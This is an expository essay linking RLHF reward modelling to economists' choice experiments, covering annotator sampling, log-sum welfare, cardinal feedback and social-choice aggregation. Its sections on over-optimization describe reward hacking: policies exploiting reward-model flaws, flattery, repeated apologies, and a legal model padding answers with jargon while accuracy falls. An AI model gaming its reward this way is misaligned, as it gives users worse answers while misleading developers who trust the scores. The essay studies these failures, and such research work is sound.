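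Kirk and colleagues drew small groups of PRISM participants, let each group pick its highest-rated model, and looked at how the wider population had rated that model. Their experiment selected among existing models instead of training new ones. Groups of 10 people tended to pick worse models than groups of 100. In the American sample, groups of 100 men tended to pick worse models for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 White participants picked models with higher average ratings across the population than representative groups did, but non-White participants were worse off, so an average over the target population can hide a loss to a minority.

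Other evidence is less direct. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained with human feedback moved towards the opinions of liberal, richer and more educated Americans. The guidelines or the prompts could also have caused the shift, since nobody varied the annotators. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) asked 550 people, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, which of two actions was preferable in various scenarios. People of different ages, genders and nationalities differed little in how often they chose actions that showed a given trait. Such averages can agree even if the groups choose those actions in different scenarios, for example if one group values caution about money and another values caution about health.

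### Speaking for oneself or for the developer

Each customer in the electricity survey answered for one household, and no researcher could say the answer was wrong. Annotators, however, often apply someone else's standard. For example, Ouyang and colleagues state that their labelers followed the researchers' instructions and that the model is aligned to the researchers' preferences.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developer's judgments to more cases than the developer has time for, provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks, or have authority to decide how the system should behave. A representative sample is essential when annotators have authority and a natural choice when the developer wants to learn what a community thinks. The developer needs annotators with relevant knowledge when the evidence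 is about facts, and annotators who understand the guidelines when they are extending its judgments.

Real guidelines leave gaps that annotators fill with their own tastes. If the guidelines were complete and annotators followed them perfectly, any careful workforce would give the same labels. Suppose the guidelines settle nine pairs in ten, and annotators in the earlier example decide the rest by their own taste in length. Short answers then win 62% of the unsettled pairs instead of 50%, which raises their overall win rate by only 1.2 points. But the unsettled pairs may include the controversial questions on which groups differ most.

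*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on verified labels with clear annotation protocols did substantially better on every test it used. Those tests have answers that their designers consider correct, so they favor consistent labeling and don't measure whose preferences the model represents. PRISM, by contrast, deliberately gave its participants no definition of a good response.

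Many annotation projects mix different roles for annotators. Coyne points out that InstructGPT's labelers had to judge whether outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which could mean judging by company policy, their own views or community standards. He also warns that a company could present its annotators as representatives of the public while overruling or screening out those who disagree, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is. He advises splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the people for each.

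A representative sample may not be the right group to judge harm. Members of a small minority may recognize harms that others miss. If the minority makes up 2% of the population, a random sample of 40 people has a 45% chance of including none of them. Recruiting extra members of the minority avoids this and makes estimates of that group's preferences more precise.

In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public deliberate to set the principles, and a language model judges responses by them. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did as well as before on standard tests. Coyne regards the judging model as extending the public body's judgments rather than the developer's.

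### Opt-in panels in choice experiments

Choice experiments and preference annotation share a sampling weakness, since many choice experiments also use opt-in panels. Robbennolt and colleagues note that most surveys are voluntary. Andrews and Oster (2017), in *Weighting for External Validity*, point out that the results of even a randomized experiment on volunteers may not apply to other people. PRISM's census-matched samples resemble those of many published surveys. The survey methods for dealing with this weakness can carry over to annotation. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends that developers define a target population, set quotas for its main groups and recruit through several channels.

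Screening annotators for agreement with the developer selects people by their choices. Suppose the researchers always prefer short answers and hire applicants who agree with them on at least 15 of 20 test pairs. About 42% of people who choose short answers 70% of the time would pass, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 of those who choose them 30% of the time. Weighting by age could not correct this, since the few older people who passed would mostly have unusual tastes or unusual luck. OpenAI accepted applicants partly on whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75% of the time, although its tests were not about length. Such screening makes sense when annotators are meant to extend the developer's judgments, but not when they are meant to represent users.

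A survey-like approach can also be expensive. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) estimates that capturing the range of beliefs about a single text takes dozens or hundreds of annotators. One project it describes collected toxicity labels from 641 people, but for only 15 texts. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between collecting more opinions on each text and labeling more texts.

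### Prompts are a sample too

Policy training maximizes the average reward over a distribution of prompts ($\rho$ in Liu and colleagues' notation), so developers need a target population of prompts as well as of people. *Large Language Models as Subpopulation Representative Models* (2023) cites work that compares experiments using the first prompts researchers think of to convenience sampling.

An unbalanced set of prompts is often less harmful than an unbalanced set of people, because a reward model receives the prompt as input but usually has no information about the annotator. If 95% of the prompts are about programming and 5% are about medicine, selection depends on a variable the model includes. A sufficiently flexible reward model can then learn what people want from each kind of answer, although its medical scores will be less precise. The exact solution to the penalized training problem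 also has a separate best policy for each prompt, so the mix does not affect it. But a real network shares its parameters across prompts, so training mostly on programming prompts can leave the medical answers worse.

The mix of prompts directly affects the results when a developer averages over prompts, for example to rank models. PRISM asked for conversations about controversial topics, conversations about personal values, and unrestricted conversations. One open model, zephyr-7b, ranked highly on controversial topics but not in the unrestricted conversations, and Anthropic's claude-2 did the reverse.

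When annotators write their own prompts, the topics also depend on who the annotators are. Kirk and colleagues found that older participants asked more about elections and travel than younger ones, and that Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region. Giving older annotators more weight therefore gives more weight to questions about elections and travel. This is appropriate if the aim is to serve users with the questions they actually ask, but it distorts estimates of what the whole public thinks of answers about elections, because younger people have too little say. Those estimates require people from every group to judge the same prompts, as at least ten annotators did for each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment.

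## Predicting welfare and optimizing a reward

Economists often use estimates of people's tastes to calculate how much better off those people would be with different options. Once developers have fitted a reward model, they train a language model to score well on it. Both calculations lead to a formula called the log-sum, but the log-sum measures people's welfare only under assumptions that reward training does not meet.

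### The log-sum

In the random utility model, a person gets the utility of the option they pick, which is the largest $V_j+\varepsilon_j$. The largest is below a number $t$ only if all of them are. With independent standard Gumbel terms, the probability of that is

$$\prod_j \exp\!\big(-e^{-(t-V_j)}\big)=\exp\!\big(-e^{-(t-L)}\big),\qquad L=\log\sum_j e^{V_j}.$$

This is another Gumbel distribution, shifted by $L$, so the person's expected utility is $L$ plus a constant of about 0.58. The constant cancels in any comparison between two situations. $L$ is called the log-sum because it is the logarithm of the sum in the denominator of the logit formula.

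If two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the log-sum is $\log(e+1)=1.31$. Adding an option worth 0.5 raises it to 1.68. If a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility, the gain of 0.37 is worth about \$0.73. As de Jong, Daly and colleagues (2005), in *The logsum as an evaluation measure*, present it, the general formula for the change in a person's consumer surplus is

$$\Delta CS=\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big[\log\sum_j e^{V_j^{\text{after}}}-\log\sum_j e^{V_j^{\text{before}}}\Big],$$

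where $\alpha$ is the utility of one more dollar. If price enters utility as a linear term, $\alpha$ is the price coefficient with its sign reversed.

Take the earlier pair of electricity offers, with the local utility charging 9 cents and an unfamiliar company 7. Compared with having only the local utility, having both is worth 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour to a household with average tastes. It is worth 1.7 cents to a household one standard deviation less attached to its local utility and 0.2 cents to one a standard deviation more attached. Since all these figures are in cents, an analyst can add them up and compare the total with the cost of opening the market. (This counts a cent equally for rich and poor households, which not everyone accepts.)

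The calculation requires the price coefficient to stay the same before and after the change, which De Jong and colleagues consider reasonable when the change is small relative to people's incomes. The options must also lie within the range that the survey studied, because a coefficient estimated from ordinary electricity prices is a poor guide to choices at a price of 50 cents. The random terms must be independent, which fails when one option is an exact copy of another. Adding a copy of the option worth 0 raises the log-sum to 1.55, an apparent gain of \$0.48, although the customer gets nothing new. The calculation also requires that people choose for themselves.

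### The log-sum in reward training

The penalized objective in reward training also has a log-sum as its maximum. The derivation of DPO wrote the reward as $r=\lambda\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\lambda\log Z(x)$. Averaged over the best policy's responses, the first term equals the penalty, which the objective subtracts. What remains is

$$\lambda\log Z(x)=\lambda\log\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

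An economist would get the same expression, up to a constant, for a person whose utilities are $r+\lambda\log\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and whose random terms are $\lambda$ times the standard size.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses with rewards of 1 and 0, the reference model produces each half of the time, and $\lambda$ is 1. The best policy gives the better response 73% of the time, and the objective reaches 0.62. If there is a third response with a reward of 0.5, and the reference model produces each a third of the time, the maximum falls to 0.58. A customer can ignore an unwanted option, so a new option never lowers their log-sum. In reward training, however, adding a mediocre response can lower the reference model's probability of the better one, and restoring that probability incurs a larger penalty.

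A more important difference is that the language model chooses for the user. When a customer picks the option with the lower $V$, as 27% do in the two-option example, the random term has made that option better for them. Averaged over all customers, the modelled part of utility contributes 0.73 and picking what suits them at the time adds 0.58, for a total of 1.31, the log-sum. A policy that draws responses with the same probabilities gives users only the 0.73, because its draws are unrelated to what each user wants. Always giving the response with the higher $V$ would yield 1.

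How much users lose depends on what the random term contains. De Jong and colleagues note that it can reflect either factors the analyst has not measured or mistakes by the person choosing. If it is all mistakes, customers who choose for themselves also get only 0.73. Otherwise, a chatbot could recover some of the lost value by showing two drafts and letting the user pick one, although the user would have to read both.

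### A reward without a price

Reward models have no price coefficient. They measure reward in units of the noise in annotators' choices, so a developer cannot tell from the score whether an improvement is worth the extra computing cost. Deciding which improvements matter most is also hard. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, an improvement worth 100, while a second model gives slightly better answers to the other two, worth 0.2 each. The second model wins two of the three comparisons even though its improvements are worth far less.

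No training method that uses only "this response is better" labels can always find the best model. Suppose one model does better on one prompt and a second model does better on another. Two developers could agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would then supply identical labels but prefer different models.

In a logit model, the frequency of choices reveals the strength of preferences only if the random terms are about the same size on every prompt and the data include repeated comparisons or features shared between responses. Whitfill and Slocum point out that nearly everyone would choose a response without an obvious spelling mistake over the same response with one, and accurate health advice over dangerously wrong advice. Logit would treat the two improvements as equally large.

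Their remedy is cardinal feedback, labels that record how much better one response is than the other. They asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one response with the other, and collected answers for more than 25,000 pairs. The labelers reported that this took about 6% to 10% longer than ordinary labeling. Replacing an error code with a full answer about data structures was valued at 6.34, while replacing a chatty definition of "nuclear family" with a more formal one was valued at 0.13.

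To train on these values, Whitfill and Slocum changed DPO to match the stated value $w$ instead of predicting the winner:

$$\Big(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\Big)^2 .$$

They compared the two methods in a small task where labelers could judge whole models that differed on three prompts, and in ordinary training on their dataset:

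| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the model the labeler prefers (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, where the methods disagree (48 cases) | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Produces the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Produces the preferred response when only style differs | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a test of chat responses | 3.8% | 5.9% |

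Training on payments made the model more accurate on the pairs that people valued more, but somewhat worse on style. It did not raise the model's overall accuracy.

Nobody actually paid, and people often overstate what they would spend in hypothetical questions. A choice experiment would include a real payment, for example by offering a choice between response A and response B plus 20 cents. Payments do not solve every problem, since an annotator who cannot recognize a medical error will not pay to remove it. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each labeler's values by their standard deviation. This is harmless for their goal of learning one developer's preferences, but it would remove the information about who cares more if the goal were to add up the preferences of many users.

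### Why optimization magnifies error

Suppose the true quality of responses and the error in the reward model's scores are independent standard normal variables. A score is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the highest of 100 scores averages about $2.51\times1.41=3.5$. Half of the variance in scores comes from quality, so the true quality of the selected response is on average half its score, or about 1.8. Selecting on true quality would have given an average of 2.5.

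The error was harmless on average across all 100 responses, but it mattered once the highest score was selected. Economists call this the winner's curse. Halving every score would correct the prediction without changing which response ranks first. Searching more responses still helps in this example, since the best of 10,000 scores 5.4 and is worth 2.7.

When a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning occasionally enormous, searching over more responses can lower the quality of the one selected. Suppose the model scores quality perfectly, except that one response in 1,000, regardless of its quality, triggers a flaw that adds 10 points. Scores would still have a correlation of 0.95 with quality. The best-scoring of 100 responses would have an average quality of about 2.3. With 1,000 responses, there is a 63% chance that at least one triggers the flaw and wins because of it, so the winner's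 average quality drops to about 1.4.

Errors that are negatively correlated with quality can be worse still. If flattery raises the score but makes answers less useful, selecting for high scores partly selects for bad answers. If quality and error are normally distributed with a correlation of −0.8, and the error's standard deviation is twice that of quality, the best-scoring of 100 responses is on average 1.1 standard deviations of quality worse than an average response.

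The direction of the error matters more than its size. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score makes the scores wrong but doesn't change the rankings. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues that found true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise, depending on the conditions.

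### Experiments on over-optimization

Over-optimization, a form of reward hacking, occurs when a policy's score keeps rising while its true quality falls. In the early scaling study, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed "gold" reward model as the true standard, because human judgments of every output would have been expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) reports that the gold score at first rose like the square root of the policy's divergence from the reference model, then fell. Gao and his coauthors also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

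Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their theory, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly like

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the allowed divergence. A developer should therefore let the divergence grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Data has sharply diminishing returns: if the gain is exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases it by only 40%.

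They tested the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 responses and picked the highest-reward response from samples of different sizes. The peak gold score followed the law closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.992 for the smallest reward model, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). The relationship persisted when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

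The theory assumes normally distributed quality, so it does not cover heavy tails. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold model to find where quality peaked, but a developer has to decide when to stop optimizing without one.

Over-optimization still occurred in other 2026 experiments, including with newer kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions received rewards for meeting written criteria. On a different set of medical questions, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then declined, while the training measure rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

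The decline can also start almost immediately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the following early measurements from a model trained on legal reasoning, with accuracy measured on 84 held-out questions:

| Training step | Reward | Accuracy | Divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | 50.0% | 0.0009 |
| 30 | −0.342 | 44.0% | 0.0020 |
| 45 | −0.088 | 33.3% | 0.0073 |

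By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and got only 4 right that it had previously answered incorrectly. Its answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon, which are the kinds of cues that stop predicting quality once training rewards them.

### Penalties, fresh labels and pessimism

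The penalty for diverging from the reference model limits how far a policy can move, but not in which direction. Suppose the policy may diverge by at most 2.5. With a flawless reward model, the best policy would raise quality by 2.24. With the 10-point flaw described earlier, the policy that maximizes the score uses most of the permitted divergence to exploit the flaw. It triggers the flaw in 43% of its responses and raises quality by only 0.66.

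The legal model lost a third of its accuracy between steps 15 and 45 while its measured divergence stayed below 0.01. Training software often reports divergence per token (a word or part of a word), and 0.007 per token adds up to about 2 over 300 tokens, so the policy may have moved further than it appears to in the table. Either way, a developer who watched only the reward and the divergence would have had little warning of the drop in accuracy.

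Fresh labels on the trained policy's own responses address the direction of the error. About 20 responses would trigger the 10-point flaw in a sample of 10,000 pairs from the reference model, compared with about 8,600 in the same number of pairs from the trained policy, and annotators would soon mark those down. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to overrate apologies and a policy that apologized persistently until training collapsed. Annotators would easily notice the repeated apologies, but they would be less likely to notice that a legal citation does not support the argument, especially if training has made the policy better at misleading them.

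The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows over-optimization, though each retraining helps less. Collecting labels constantly is also expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes using the policy's internal representations to update the reward model between rounds of labelling. This can help the reward model track changes in the policy, but it does not add information about what people want.

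Liu and colleagues, who estimated how rational annotators are, propose pessimistic selection to deal with errors due to limited data. It chooses the response with the highest lower confidence bound. Suppose response A scores 3.0 with a standard error of 1.0, and response B scores 2.6 with a standard error of 0.2. Ordinary selection picks A because its score is higher. Pessimistic selection picks B because its one-sided 95% lower bound is 2.3, compared with 1.4 for A. They prove that the rule's expected loss, compared with perfect knowledge of the reward, shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ labels.

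The proof assumes a correctly specified model with known features. If all annotators overrate confident answers, more labels narrow the interval around the wrong value, and the rule becomes more likely to select them. Pessimism therefore helps with unfamiliar responses but does not correct mistakes that annotators share.

### Companies that optimize products

Economists may object that companies have always optimized products against estimated tastes. An electricity supplier can use the Revelt and Train estimates to find the most attractive combination of price and contract length, and the winner's curse applies to that choice too. With errors as large as in the first example, the best-looking of 12 offers would have an estimated value of 2.3 and a true value of 1.15.

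The objection is right about the basic statistical problem. But the supplier chooses among offers much like those in the survey, and it will learn from its sales whether customers accept them. Reward training searches a vast set of texts for whatever raises the score, including kinds of text that no annotator judged. Users can stop using a chatbot, but if they cannot tell its answers are wrong, usage figures will not reveal the problem.

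Some businesses fall in between, such as those Rawat describes that use reinforcement learning for pricing and recommendations. Their systems can test many options and get quick feedback from purchases or clicks. But clicks are an imperfect measure of what people value, so these companies face much the same problem as chatbot developers. Rawat also says that economists work mostly on estimating objectives, while engineers usually take the objective as given and optimize it. An engineer who does this with a fitted reward overlooks the error in the estimate.

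### Adding up different people's rewards

A developer with a perfect estimate of each person's reward would still have to decide how to combine the rewards. Shirali and colleagues argue that a single policy for everyone should maximize a weighted sum of the rewards of different types of user, with the average as the natural choice. They require that any two sets of individual rewards that would produce the same choices also lead to the same combined ranking of responses. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only an affine combination (a weighted sum plus a constant) meets this requirement.

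Their earlier example of two groups shows why. Choices do not reveal the level of a person's rewards, so adding 5 to all of group B's rewards changes no choice:

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Group B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Group B plus 5 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards, before | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Lower of the two rewards, after | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Average, before | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |
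| Average, after | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

A max-min rule picks the response that is best for whoever fares worst. It picks $y_3$ before the change and $y_1$ after it, although the choice data would be identical. Averaging people's rewards ranks $y_2$ first both times. Nash welfare, which multiplies the rewards instead, fails in the same way as max-min.

The argument shows only that ordinary labels do not identify the worst-off group, not that a developer should ignore that group. If annotators also compared responses with getting no answer, as suggested earlier, levels of reward would have a common zero and max-min would have a definite meaning. A developer could also apply max-min to each group's gain over the reference model, which does not change when a constant is added to a group's rewards. If the reference model produces the three responses equally often, a policy that gives $y_1$ 58% of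 the time and $y_2$ 42% of the time gains 0.21 for both groups. This rule falls outside the proof because a response's value to a group depends on the rewards of other responses.

The proof also treats the size of each group's rewards as known, which assumes that a unit of reward means the same for everyone. If group A's random terms are twice as large as group B's, its true rewards are 12, 2 and 8, and the average puts $y_1$ first.

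*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) lists MaxMin-RLHF, a training method built on the max-min rule, and personalization as proposals for handling diverse preferences. Such methods need richer data than one anonymous comparison per person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* gives an example in which the choice of rule matters. One response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half of people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but max-min and Nash welfare both favour the first.

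Developers sometimes change the aggregation rule unintentionally. If they replace the several labels on each pair with the majority label before fitting the reward, they get the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many rivals they beat in majority votes, instead of the usual Borda count. A reward model with limited features can fail even when everyone agrees. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes a proof that a linear reward can score a response below one that every annotator considers worse, because a single set of weights must also fit all the other comparisons.

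### How much welfare anonymous labels can lose

Anonymous labels cannot identify the average reward, but a developer can still ask how bad the resulting policy might be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone follows a logit with the same scale $s$. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

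$$\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-s}}{1-e^{-s}}$$

when there are many responses. The bound is 1.08 for $s=1$ and 2.53 for $s=5$.

Suppose $s=5$, and 20% of people value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 80% value that response at 0 and all others at 0.1. When that response is compared with another, the minority almost always picks it, and the majority picks the other response 62% of the time. Every response therefore wins about half of its comparisons, so the labels do not show which one the minority strongly prefers. But that response has an average utility of 0.20, while each of the others has 0.08.

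Without a limit on divergence, RLHF's distortion is at least about $s$ for large $s$ and at most the square of the bound above, so at most 6.4 for $s=5$. With a limit, it can grow exponentially in $s$. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, nearly all comparisons involve a popular response that the reference model almost never gives. The fitted rewards are accurate for that response but badly wrong for the other two, and the policy can realistically choose only between those two. Gölz and colleagues don't know whether RLHF can do this badly when the compared responses come from the reference model.

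Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion, with or without the limit. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half of the time, on average, against those of any other permitted policy. In the example with groups A and B, it would choose $y_2$ however often $y_3$ appears in the data, because $y_2$ wins every direct comparison. In the earlier cycle of three responses, where each beats one rival and loses to the other, it would give each response a third of the time. It can still choose the wrong response, as in the earlier example where a 70% majority mildly prefers A and the minority strongly prefers B. There it picks A, although B has the higher average utility.

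Giving different users different responses can yield higher average utility than any single policy. If half of users value only the first of two responses and half value only the second, any single policy has an average utility of one half, while a policy that conditions on each user's group can achieve 1. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that may overlap, such as older users and programmers. With enough data, the method achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group at once. It still needs only one comparison per person, but the developer must specify the groups in advance and know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use.

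A test of the method used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training and held-out ratings to measure welfare. The method's average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Averaging ratings assumes that a given rating means the same amount of enjoyment for everyone, but PRISM's participants differed considerably in how generously they scored.
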